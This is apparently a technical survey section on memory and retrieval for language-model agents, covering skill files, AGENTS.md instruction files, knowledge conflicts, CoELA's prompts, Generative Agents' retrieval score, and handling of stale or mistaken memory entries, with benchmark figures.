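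A language model built a knowledge graph for Minecraft, with 703 nodes and 1,653 links, from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. To plan a task, the program finds the goal by similarity search, follows the links to its prerequisites and puts that part of the graph into the prompt. Following links is more reliable than searching for each prerequisite separately, because a search for "diamond axe" might not return the recipe for a furnace.

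The graph made a large difference to Llama 3.2-Vision, an open model. On 66 Minecraft tasks with 30 runs each, the agent with the graph completed 72.3% of the runs requiring gold items and 66.1% of those requiring diamond items. With Gemma 3, another open model, the figures were 72.2% and 31.7%. The best alternative method completed at most 7.5% of the gold runs and 11.5% of the diamond runs. A stronger model might need less help tracking prerequisites.

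Minecraft is also the only domain in which anyone has tested these graphs, and it suits them unusually well because every item has an exact recipe. The graphs can't represent loops, such as fixing a program, testing it and fixing it again, and they don't learn from the agent's experience. A language model extracts the links and may introduce the same ordering mistakes that the graphs are supposed to prevent, so *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* recommends checking the links against the source documents.

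### Skill files for coding agents

Most written procedures that agents use today are less formal. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, with instructions in ordinary language, and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. Anthropic published the format in October 2025. The agent can read each skill's name and short description, and loads the full instructions when they seem relevant. Skills.sh, a public directory, listed more than 1.55 million skills by September 2026.

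Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills people chose for each task. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, which is much more common in training data. Short and medium-length skills raised pass rates by about 20 points, while exhaustive ones raised pass rates by only 0.7 points.

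Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, found that skills gave almost no benefit on average. They wrote ten tasks for each of 98 public software-engineering skills, based on what the skill was meant to help with. Four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task with and without the skill. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no significant effect.

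Task selection probably explains part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which inflates the average gain. Han and colleagues included such tasks, and their agents already did well without help. However, a test with ten tasks per skill can easily miss a small effect. Testing 98 skills at a 5% threshold could also produce about five false positives, so some of the six skills with significant results may have no real effect.

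The most helpful skill in *SWE-Skills-Bench* probably has a real effect, since it helped in all four combinations and raised the average from 59.6% to 77.3%. It explains how to manage a program's settings with Viper, a software library. Agents used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill, but in only 20 of 40 without it. In the other 20, they wrote their own code for reading settings, which often failed the checks. The models presumably already knew of Viper, since half the runs without the skill used it, so the skill mainly reminded them of a suitable procedure. Similarly, a study summarised in *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found that skills mostly kept the agent to a procedure (65.7% of cases) and rarely added knowledge (4.5%).

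A reminder doesn't help an agent that would have done the right thing anyway. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran on GPT-5.4 mini, it installed the necessary tools in all ten tasks with a skill for testing web software, but in only four without it. The other three combinations of agent and model already installed them in nine or ten tasks without the skill, and gained no consistent benefit from it. Yang (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, likewise found that the ranking of skills carries over poorly from one model to another, and that the losses skills cause are concentrated in easy tasks. Yang compared skills with irrelevant text of the same length to separate the effect of the advice from that of a longer prompt.

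In practice, an agent also has to find the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) made this progressively harder on 84 of the SkillsBench tasks. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Skills available | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 35.4% |
| Skills chosen for the task, all loaded on instruction | 55.4% |
| The same skills, with the agent deciding which to load | 51.2% |
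| The same skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| A collection of 34,000 that the agent must search, with the chosen skills included | 40.1% |
| The same collection without the chosen skills | 38.4% |

Claude loaded all of the chosen skills in just 49% of runs, even when no others were available. Two open models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with skills from the general collection than with none. Liu and colleagues also argue that the chosen skills revealed too much of the solution. For a task about flood records, three skills together supplied the data source, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Li and colleagues had screened skills for leaked answers, but evidently a skill can pass such a screen and still contain most of a solution.

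An agent can do better if it adapts retrieved skills to the task before using them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with no skills written for it, searching for skills and adapting them raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%.

In the SkillsBench experiments, agents that wrote their own skills from scratch scored 8 to 12 points lower than agents without skills. Some never opened the files they had written, and others followed confidently worded but wrong instructions. These agents wrote their skills before attempting the task. Voyager's self-written functions were useful, probably because it saved only those that had just worked in the game.

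### Repository instruction files

Many software projects also have an instruction file for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent's software puts it into the prompt at the start of every task, so the agent doesn't have to find it. A typical file describes the project's folders, the commands for running its tests and any conventions for contributors.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Files the agents generated themselves lowered it by about 2 points, which could also be chance, and raised the cost by 23%.

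The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the files mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. The files' descriptions of the project's folders had no clear benefit, since agents with the files reached the relevant code no sooner than agents without them.

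All the tasks were in Python, which is so common in training data that the models may already have known most of what the files contained. A file for a rarer language might help more. Gloaguen and colleagues also measured success only by whether the new code passed its tests. If a project's developers want everyone to use uv, a file that gets agents to use it is useful even if the pass rate stays the same. The researchers recommend limiting the files to requirements that an agent could not learn from the project's existing documentation.

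### When training and stored text disagree

Suppose CoELA's map shows a banana in the office, but the backbone's training would lead the agent to look in the kitchen. The map should take priority because it records where the agent saw the banana. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) calls a contradiction between a model's training and its prompt a knowledge conflict.

In the standard example, a prompt contradicts what a model has memorised by stating that the capital of France is London. Models often keep to the memorised fact, according to earlier research reviewed in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*.

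*Task Matters* (2025) tested how well models follow instructions to use either a supplied passage or what they learned in training. When told to answer from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its training, and relied more on its training if the passage was less plausible. When told to ignore the passage and use only their training, the models also did worse if the two conflicted. Telling a model to use one source therefore didn't fully stop it from using the other, except on tasks that required no background knowledge.

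These experiments used passages of text, not an agent's own records. Reading the banana's location from the prompt takes little background knowledge, and no training text mentions that banana, so a model will probably follow the map. Knowledge in the weights is more likely to mislead the model about general rules. In Minecraft, GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as fuel, which the game doesn't allow, and sometimes proposed making copper swords, which didn't exist in the game at the time. An error message can correct one attempt, but the error stays in the weights, so the model can repeat the mistake in the next task unless the agent stores the correction.

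Models seem to adopt instructions about how to work more readily than facts that contradict their training, as the results for uv and Viper suggest. They can also follow such instructions too closely. In one *SWE-Skills-Bench* task, the agent had to create four files in the folder `ci/`. Without a skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed all 16 checks. With a skill whose template named a different folder, it put the files there and failed 14, even though the prompt contained both the task and the template. Han and colleagues therefore advise skill authors to avoid fixed paths and values that a task might need to override.

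*Procedural Memory for Language Agents* proposes a rule for settling conflicts between a model and a goal graph. The graph sets the order of the steps, and the model determines whether each goal has been met. If the model's confidence is low, the agent must look for evidence in its surroundings or ask a person. Nobody has tested this rule yet, and it doesn't protect against errors the model makes with high confidence.

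A household robot could similarly rely on observations for places it has searched and on trained expectations for places it hasn't. For this to work, the prompt has to distinguish an empty room from an unexplored one. CoELA's prompt does so by stating whether the agent has explored all, part or none of each room. Without that information, the robot could keep returning to a kitchen it has already searched because it expects food to be there.

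## From stored memory to a plan

A planner can use a stored fact only if that fact reaches its prompt. CoELA's stores are small enough for the program to describe all of them in every prompt, so the language model picks out the relevant facts. An agent with a larger store has to select entries first, and the selection can strongly influence what the agent does next.

### How CoELA builds its prompts

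CoELA uses ordinary code to fill text templates with the current contents of its memory stores and join the results, without searching the stores. Zhang and colleagues build the prompt for drafting a message from five parts: instructions, the goal, a description of the current state, past actions and past messages. A note at the end restricts what the model may write.

The planning prompt has the same five parts with slightly different instructions, followed by a lettered list of available actions. GPT-4 only has to pick a letter, so it can usually choose an action the code supports without worked examples in the prompt. The prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", which gets the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The temperature, which controls randomness, was 0.7, so the same prompt could lead to different choices.

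Drafting the message first lets the planner compare a specific message with the agent's other options. In one episode, Alice asked Bob to share his progress, and he then found a plate, the last object the team needed. He picked it up without reporting it because a message would only have delayed the finish. In another, Bob found a target object when his container was full, so he told Alice where it was and asked her to come and help.

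GPT-3.5 drafted useless messages more often than GPT-4 did. Even with GPT-4, turning off communication between two CoELA agents didn't slow them significantly, so the extra model call brought them little benefit. Messages helped more with human partners, who finished sooner when CoELA could send them and rated their trust in it at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.7 when it couldn't.

The wording of the prompts matters too. Suprabha, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cooperation in Collaborative Embodied AI*, tried different language models and prompting methods in CoELA. With Gemma 3, an open model, their best combination was 22% more efficient than the original system.

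### One prompt in detail

The C-WAH prompt with the two apples shows what the model has to do with all this text.

| Part of the prompt | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The task | Put one wine, one pancake, one poundcake, one juice and one apple on the kitchen table |
| State | Semantic store | Alice is in the kitchen with empty hands, near apple 386 and nine unchecked containers. Bob is also there, holding apple 387. The bathroom has an unchecked cabinet. The living room and bedroom are unexplored. |
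| Messages | Episodic log | Alice asked Bob to check the living room and bedroom. Bob replied that he was in the living room, had found apple 387 and would check the bathroom and bedroom next. |
| Past actions | Episodic log | Alice explored the bathroom and kitchen, sent a message and checked kitchen cabinets 133, 134, 135 and 136. |
| Available actions | Code and current state | Send the drafted message, explore either unexplored room, check any of the ten containers or pick up apple 386 |

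The semantic store and the log list different locations for Bob, and the prompt doesn't include a time for either entry. The only clue to which is newer is that the sentence about seeing him is in the present tense.

GPT-4 missed that clue. Its written reasoning starts by correctly stating that Bob is holding apple 387, but places him in the living room. The reasoning ends with Alice continuing to search the kitchen for the remaining items, and the chosen action is to search cabinet 137.

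The choice is sensible wherever Bob is, since he has the only apple the team needs. Four other items are still missing, and Alice is in a room with nine places to look. The mistake could have mattered later, though. Once Alice finishes in the kitchen, she will have to choose between the living room and the bedroom. If she thinks Bob is still in the living room, she will probably go to the bedroom, where he has said he will be.

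Besides the second apple, the list includes other poor choices. One is the bathroom cabinet, because Bob has promised to check the bathroom. Another is the drafted message, in which Alice asks Bob to put his apple on the table and check the bedroom while she searches the kitchen. Bob has already said he will check the bedroom and has carried the apple to the room with the table, so sending the message would use one of the 250 steps and achieve very little.

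GPT-4's output included no reason for choosing cabinet 137 over a fridge, which seems a more likely place for juice. The action log ends with cabinets 133 to 136, so the model may have just continued the sequence.

### Selecting entries by similarity

An agent that runs for months can't print its whole log. The usual solution is to compare vectors, as some of the semantic maps do to find objects. The program converts the query and each entry into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and typically compares them by cosine similarity:

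cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions affect the result. If the query is (1, 0), an entry at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 and an entry at (0, 1) has a similarity of 0, though real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. The program puts the highest-scoring entries into the prompt.

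A developer also has to decide what the query should be. A search for "lighter" will return different entries from a search for "what should Alice do next?", and the second may well miss a note about where a lighter is. Similarity scores also don't reflect how old an entry is or how serious the event it records was.

### The Generative Agents score

*Generative Agents* adds age and importance to the calculation. Its retrieval score is

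score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

All three weights (α) are 1 in the original system. The program calculates the terms as follows:

- **Recency** is 0.995 raised to the power of the number of simulated hours since the agent last retrieved the entry.
- **Importance** is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the program stores the entry. The instructions give brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. GPT-3.5 rated tidying a room 2 and asking someone out on a date 8.
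- **Relevance** is the cosine similarity between the entry and a description of the current situation.

Before adding the terms, the program rescales each one so that its lowest value among the entries becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. It then fills the available prompt space with the top-ranked entries.

Suppose a household robot has been running for several days and needs to find a lighter. The three entries below, and their ratings, are invented for illustration.

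| Entry | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Bob saw a lighter in the kitchen | 48 | 6 | 0.80 |
| B. Alice delivered a pen to the bed | 1 | 3 | 0.35 |
| C. Alice knocked over a vase and broke it | 24 | 9 | 0.20 |

The recency values are 0.995⁴⁸ = 0.786, 0.995¹ = 0.995 and 0.995²⁴ = 0.887. After rescaling, the scores are:

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
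|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.48 | 1 | 0 | 1.48 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The useful entry ranks first by a narrow margin. If Alice had broken the vase 12 hours ago instead of 24, entry C would score 1.74 and overtake it, although entry C has nothing to do with lighters. This is partly due to rescaling. With a decay factor of 0.995, an entry takes almost six days to lose half its recency, but rescaling stretches even a small difference over the whole range from 0 to 1. In a long history, the highest and lowest recency values are further apart, so a day or two matters less.

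Recency is measured from the last time an entry was retrieved. If the program retrieves only entry A, A's recency rises to 1, and repeating the search immediately would give A a score of 2.5. LangChain's *time weighted retriever*, a ready-made component that combines recency with similarity, measures time in the same way. Frequently used entries therefore stay near the top of the results, even if they are old or outdated.

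*Generative Agents* describes a test in which Isabella, a character who runs a café, was asked what she was passionate about. When the model read a summary of all her experiences, it gave a vague answer about event collaborations and the café's cleanliness. When it read entries retrieved from her memory instead, it mentioned making people feel welcome and the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

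According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, most retrieval-based memories still use this score. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), for instance, agents that host and attend events retrieve memories by a weighted score, and a language model rates the importance of each memory. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of travel in a city, keeps recency and importance but matches entries by keyword, by meaning, and by place and time. Matching by place would suit a household robot, which often needs to know what happened in the room it is about to enter.

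### Storing the plan itself

The characters in *Generative Agents* store their plans in the same stream as their observations. Without a plan, a model given the time and the character's background would send a student named Klaus to lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1 p.m. Each choice is plausible by itself. The program therefore has the model outline the day and then fill in the details, giving each activity a place, a starting time and a duration. Retrieval can return these plans along with past events, and the character can change them if something unexpected happens.

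CoELA has no store for plans, so an intention that takes several actions to carry out can get lost. At step 1,313 of the transport task, the prompt includes Alice's intention to fetch a pen and then a basket only because she had told Bob about it and the message was still in the log.

### Retrieval that the model requests

In the systems above, the program runs the search and the model receives only the results. MemGPT and eMEM give the model search tools, so it can write its own query, read the results and search again with different words. In the lighter example, it could follow up on Bob's sighting by searching for any later use of the lighter. The drawbacks are the risk of memory blindness and the time each extra search takes.

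*Hippocampus* reports that time on LoCoMo, measured from the start of a search until the retrieved text is ready, before the model begins its answer. MemGPT took 33.6 seconds on average and processed about 16,900 tokens per question. By the researchers' count, a LoCoMo conversation averages about 16,000 tokens, so MemGPT processed more text than it would have by reading the whole conversation once.

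If a robot searches its memory before each of 50 decisions in a task, a delay of this length adds up to 28 minutes of waiting. CoELA has no such delay, because filling in a template takes almost no time.

### Where the time goes

The *Hippocampus* researchers also measured how much of the delay came from the search itself, as opposed to the other work involved in retrieval.

| System | Share of retrieval time spent searching | Greatest possible speed-up from a faster search |
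|---|---|---|
| ReadAgent | 85% | 6.7 times |
| MemoryBank | 81% | 5.3 times |
| A-Mem | 48% | 1.9 times |
| MemoryOS | 47% | 1.9 times |

The right-hand column is calculated from the measured shares. If searching takes a share s of the time, making it instantaneous still leaves 1 − s, so the system can become at most 1 / (1 − s) times as fast. Searching is the main bottleneck in ReadAgent and MemoryBank, but A-Mem and MemoryOS spend slightly more than half of their time on something else. The researchers nevertheless conclude that searching is the main bottleneck in all the systems they tested.

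Their own system, also called Hippocampus, replaces embeddings with short strings of bits. It stores each conversation as a sequence of tokens and gives every token a signature, which depends on the words around it. To answer a question, it works as follows:

1. A language model picks out keywords from the question, and the program computes their signatures.
2. The program compares these with the stored signatures and counts the bits that differ. For example, 10110010 and 10100011 differ in two places. Processors can do this very quickly.
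3. If the number of differing bits is below a set limit, the program looks up which message the token belongs to and retrieves the exact text of that message.

Hippocampus took 1.08 seconds and processed about 1,300 tokens per question. Longer signatures made the answers more accurate, but search time grew roughly in proportion to signature length.

Hippocampus's speed did not reduce its accuracy much in this comparison. It had the highest word overlap with the reference answers on three of LoCoMo's four question types, and came second to MemOS on single-hop questions. On LongMemEval-S it was the most accurate system for every question type, but the scores were low. It correctly answered 69% of questions about something the user had said in a single session, 20% of those that combined several sessions and 17% of those about time. At that accuracy, a robot that had to combine old observations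 would still get most of its answers wrong.

### How past episodes influence new ones

Unlike CoELA, many agents keep records of earlier tasks and put the most similar ones into the prompt as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how such records affect three agents, mostly with GPT-4o mini as the backbone.

| Agent | What it does | Test tasks | Past records in each prompt |
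|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records | 2,392 | 4 |
| AgentDriver | Predicts the path a car should take over the next few seconds | 2,000 | 1 |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Identifies the type of attack in network traffic | 1,200 | 3 |

Each record contains the input of a past task and the agent's output. The agents started with 100 or 180 records. As they added more, they found closer matches for each new task, and their outputs became more similar to those in the retrieved records, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call "experience-following". For EHRAgent, they measured output similarity with a tool for detecting plagiarised code. They also found the pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

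This correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents copy their records, because similar tasks usually have similar correct answers. An experiment with AgentDriver provides better evidence. Xiong and colleagues kept the retrieved records for each task the same, but replaced the agent's past outputs in them with the correct paths. The agent's performance changed immediately, so the outputs in the records influenced its driving. In another test, they added random errors to AgentDriver's starting records and let it store nothing new. Its success rate fell sharply within 500 tasks.

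Copying becomes a problem when an agent stores its own mistakes. AgentDriver might retrieve a poor path, produce a similar one and save it as an example for later tasks. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. When AgentDriver stored everything, it fell further behind the version with correct paths as the run went on.

### Choosing which episodes to store

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records. One kept only the initial records, and another added every completed task. The other two stored a result only if it passed a check. For the weak check, a language model judged the result. The strict check stood in for a human reviewer by comparing the result with the correct answer.

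The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed successfully, with the final number of records in brackets.

| What the agent stores | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Results that pass the weak check | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
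| Results that pass the strict check | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing. With the strict check, EHRAgent more than doubled its success rate, and AgentDriver gained 10 points. The CIC-IoT Agent's results differ so little that most of the differences could be due to chance.

EHRAgent added about 1,780 records with the weak check but completed only about 750 tasks correctly, so more than half of the new records must have contained wrong answers. It still did much better than with its initial records alone, perhaps because it can learn from code that is partly right. But AgentDriver, which reads a single example, did slightly worse with the weak check than with no new records.

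Most agents couldn't match the strict check in practice, because an agent that already had the correct answers wouldn't need to do the tasks. How close an agent can get depends on the task. CoELA can easily confirm that it has delivered a pen, but not that a message to Bob was worth sending.

### Removing records that don't help

Some records make poor examples even though they look relevant. The agent retrieves one because its input closely matches the new task, but then produces a quite different output. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. They tested three rules for removing records:

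- **By use:** delete a record that the agent has rarely or never retrieved during the last 200 or 300 tasks.
- **By results:** delete a record if the agent has retrieved it at least five times and the average result of those tasks is too low.
- **Combined:** use both rules. As printed, the formula deletes a record only if it meets both conditions. However, this version left fewer records than either rule alone, so it evidently deleted records that met either condition.

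With the strict check, EHRAgent's limit for the average result was 0.7. If the agent used a record in six tasks and succeeded in four, the average would be 0.67 and the program would delete the record. This is a rough measure, since EHRAgent reads four records at a time and any of them may have caused a failure. A record that helps with difficult tasks could also fall below the limit because those tasks often fail.

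The table shows the success rates with each rule. The same check decided what to store and how good the later results were.

| Check | Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Strict | By use | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Strict | By results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Strict | Combined | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |
| Weak | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
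| Weak | By use | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Weak | By results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Weak | Combined | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |

Deleting unused records removed 60% to 85% of the store and did little harm with either check. Deleting records based on their results helped EHRAgent and the CIC-IoT Agent when the check was strict. In EHRAgent, the deleted records' inputs were about as similar to the new tasks as those of the records it kept, but their outputs were much less similar, which fits the explanation that the deleted records were poor examples.

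With the weak check, deleting records based on their results lowered the CIC-IoT Agent's success rate by almost 8 points, to well below its rate with no new records. The language model had too little knowledge of network attacks to judge the results reliably, so the program deleted good examples. A developer without a reliable way to judge success would therefore do better to delete records based on how often the agent uses them.

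Deletion by use also helped when the tasks changed. Xiong and colleagues sorted EHRAgent's tasks into three groups of similar questions and presented one group after another. The combined rule worked better than deletion by results alone, which can't remove an old record until the agent has retrieved it several times. In a separate test, they limited EHRAgent to 100 records, the number it started with. It did much better when it replaced its least useful records as it worked than it had with its original 100.

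## Memory entries that have become outdated

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CoELA's knowledge of the world may be wrong, because other agents can move objects without CoELA detecting it. They add that mismatches between the agent's memory and a partner's description make the problem harder, but they give no procedure for resolving these mismatches.

Suppose Alice saw two iPods in the office 500 frames ago, and Bob has since taken them. Her map still shows both, so the planner may send her there for nothing. A single trip can take almost a tenth of an episode.

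### Three ways for an entry to be wrong

A stale entry is a stored statement that was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is. Alice's record of the iPods is stale because the world has changed, and nothing in her memory contradicts it. She can learn this only by looking again or hearing from Bob.

A newer entry can also supersede an older one. If Bob tells Alice that he has delivered the iPods, her message log is up to date but her map is not. Alice can resolve the conflict without another observation by recognising that the two entries are about the same objects and using the later one.

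A mistaken record, unlike an outdated one, was never true. For example, the object detector may have labeled a calculator as an iPod. Comparing dates doesn't help, since the mistaken record may well be the newest. The agent has to withdraw the record and any conclusions drawn from it.

Some entries seem to contradict each other but are true under different conditions. *MemConflict* (2026) distinguishes these from true updates and incompatible records. For example, a user might want coffee at work and tea at home, and deleting either preference would be an error. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a stale memory may no longer support current decisions but still be valid as history. Someone may want to know, for instance, that the iPods were in the office earlier.

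### Walking across a changed grid

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, measured how much harm a stale map does in FrozenLake, a simple game on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent starts in one corner and has 50 moves to get to the opposite corner. It dies if it steps into a hole, and about a quarter of the cells start as holes.

The agent's memory has 64 claims, one for each cell, such as "SAFE at (2,5): Frozen ice, safe to walk". All of them are correct at first. The program then turns some ice into holes and some holes into ice, always leaving a route to the goal. It does this in one of three patterns:

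- **Scattered:** five to seven cells change before the agent starts, which makes about 6 of the 64 claims stale.
- **Clustered:** the program tries to change 12 to 16 cells in a few small areas before the start. After checks that keep the grid solvable, about 9 claims are stale on average.
- **Ongoing:** two cells may change at every fifth step during the game. About 9 claims are stale by the end.

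At each step, the language model receives the whole current grid and picks a direction. Sun and Zhang compared four strategies, which differ only in the memory text that accompanies the grid. The first supplies no memory, and the second supplies all 64 claims unchanged. In the third, the model reviews all the claims once before starting and removes those that conflict with the grid. In the fourth, a filter called OMCD, the model reviews the claims in batches of ten and repeats the review after each change during the game.

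The table shows how often each model died under clustered changes, with 250 games per figure.

| Model | No memory | Unchecked memory | One self-check | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 66.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 34.8% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Unchecked memory raised GPT-4o's death rate by 46 percentage points, Claude's and GLM's by about 20 points each, and Qwen's by 4 points. In one game, a stale claim marked cell (5,4) as safe, and GPT-4o walked into the hole there on its ninth step. With the filter, it went around the hole and reached the goal at step 26. Without memory, it ran out of moves near the goal. With unchecked memory, GPT-4o's fatal games lasted 8.5 steps on average and its successful ones 14.5, which suggests that it walked straight into holes because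 of stale claims.

GLM's results warrant some caution because its success rate is identical to three decimal places with no memory, the self-check and the filter under all three patterns of change. Such matches would be very unlikely in separate sets of 250 games. Under ongoing changes, GLM also died slightly less often with unchecked memory (3.2%) than with none (4.8%).

The filter removed most of the harm for GPT-4o and Claude, but it gave little or no advantage over having no memory. In clustered games, GPT-4o reached the goal somewhat more often with the filter (32.8%) than without memory (28.8%), while Claude did better without memory in every pattern. Using the correct answers about which claims were stale, instead of GPT-4o's judgements, brought no detectable improvement.

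This is largely due to the experiment's design. The prompt includes the whole current grid, so a correct claim only repeats what the model can already read, and a stale one contradicts it. The experiment can therefore measure the harm from memory but hardly any benefit. CoELA can't see into other rooms, so its map may be its only source of information about them. In the navigation experiment in scanned buildings, a robot with a complete and correct map reached its target about three times as often as one with no memory. A household robot would lose a lot by discarding its map to avoid stale entries.

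Sun and Zhang also tested how well each model identifies stale claims. They scored this with F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that are stale with the share of stale claims that the model flags. When the current grid was text, the four models in the table all averaged above 0.88. When it was an image, Qwen scored 0.887, but Claude's score fell by 0.13, GPT-4o's by 0.60, and GLM's by 0.83, to 0.067.

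GLM's answers seem to have depended little on the image. It flagged "safe" claims about as often when the cell was still ice (5.0%) as when it had become a hole (4.5%). It reported full confidence every time, so discarding low-confidence answers would not have caught these errors. In a small navigation test with images, filtering gave no consistent benefit. A robot that has to compare its map with camera images could have the same problem.

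### Changes that a user only implies

People often reveal a change without announcing it. For example, a user might tell an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later ask how to recover from a leg broken in a basketball game. Even if the user never mentions the bicycle again, an assistant planning their commute should realise that they can't cycle for now. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 400 scenarios like this one, with conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

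In some scenarios, the old and new remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In others, the model has to work out that a change in one attribute, such as health, affects another, such as the commute. Each scenario comes with three kinds of question:

- **Direct:** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
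- **Practical:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over both types of scenario. The last three rows are memory systems that all ran on GPT-4o mini.

| System | Direct | False premise | Practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 4% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 16% |
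| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 0% | 6% | 9% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 1% | 14% | 8% |
| LightMem | 37% | 1% | 16% | 18% |
| CUPMEM | 90% | 77% | 38% | 68% |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, usually accepted a false premise, although it could often identify the same outdated fact when asked directly. Stronger models have appeared since. Some of the indirect scenarios are also ambiguous. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the model is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. The user could also be on holiday, so the benchmark may mark some reasonably cautious answers as wrong.

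Most of the memory systems did no better than GPT-4o mini did by reading the history. Chao and colleagues shortened the history to fit GPT-4o mini's context window but kept both relevant conversations, which made its task easier. LightMem did better than GPT-4o mini. Its records show that for direct questions, it retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time but still answered 56% of those questions incorrectly. For questions with a false premise, 99% of the answers were wrong.

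LightMem also missed earlier chances to correct its entries. When new information arrived, its search found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. HaluMem traced most missed updates to facts that a system had never stored, whereas here LightMem had stored the old fact but left it unchanged.

CUPMEM, a prototype from Chao and colleagues, settles such conflicts when it writes to memory:

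1. It extracts possible changes from each new conversation.
2. It collects older entries about the same attribute and about others that the change might affect. After a move, for example, it also checks entries about the commute.
3. A language model decides whether each old entry is still current, is stale, needs replacing or has become uncertain.
4. When a question arrives, the system treats only current entries as true and rejects premises that rest on stale ones.

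This raised the overall score to 68%, though Gemini 3.1 Pro remained far better at practical questions. CUPMEM costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. It also relies on a list of attributes fixed in advance, so it could miss a change that the list doesn't cover.

### When memory is worse than none

Some changes show up only when a method that used to work starts to fail. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a test in which an agent must repeatedly choose the tool that works for a kind of task. Each run has 160 tasks in four phases. The correct choices are stable at first, then change slightly, then reverse, and finally return to what they were. The agent gets no signal when a phase begins.

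TEPA files each entry under a key, such as the type of task and input, and counts how often later evidence supports or contradicts it. With s supporting and f contradicting observations, it estimates the entry's reliability as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. It keeps retired entries in an archive but no longer retrieves them. This rule alone would be slow to react. An entry with 40 successes has q = 41/42 = 0.98, and it would take 95 failures to bring q below 0.3. TEPA therefore also retires an entry if its recent success rate falls below 0.34 over at least three outcomes, so two failures in three outcomes are enough.

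Zhou and colleagues compared TEPA with simpler methods in the tool test and on questions about facts that later statements replace. The table gives the success rate during the reversal and the share of factual questions answered correctly.

| Method | Tools, during the reversal | Replaced facts |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.31 | – |
| Keep every entry active | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Overwrite | 0.21 | 0.89 |
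| Clear the memory after failures | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| TEPA | 0.95 | 0.89 |

An agent that kept every entry did worse than one with no memory, because it kept choosing the tool that used to work. Overwriting failed in the same way because, in this design, the program overwrote an entry only after the agent succeeded with another tool, and the old entry kept the agent from trying one. When the new facts were stated outright, overwriting worked exactly as well as TEPA.

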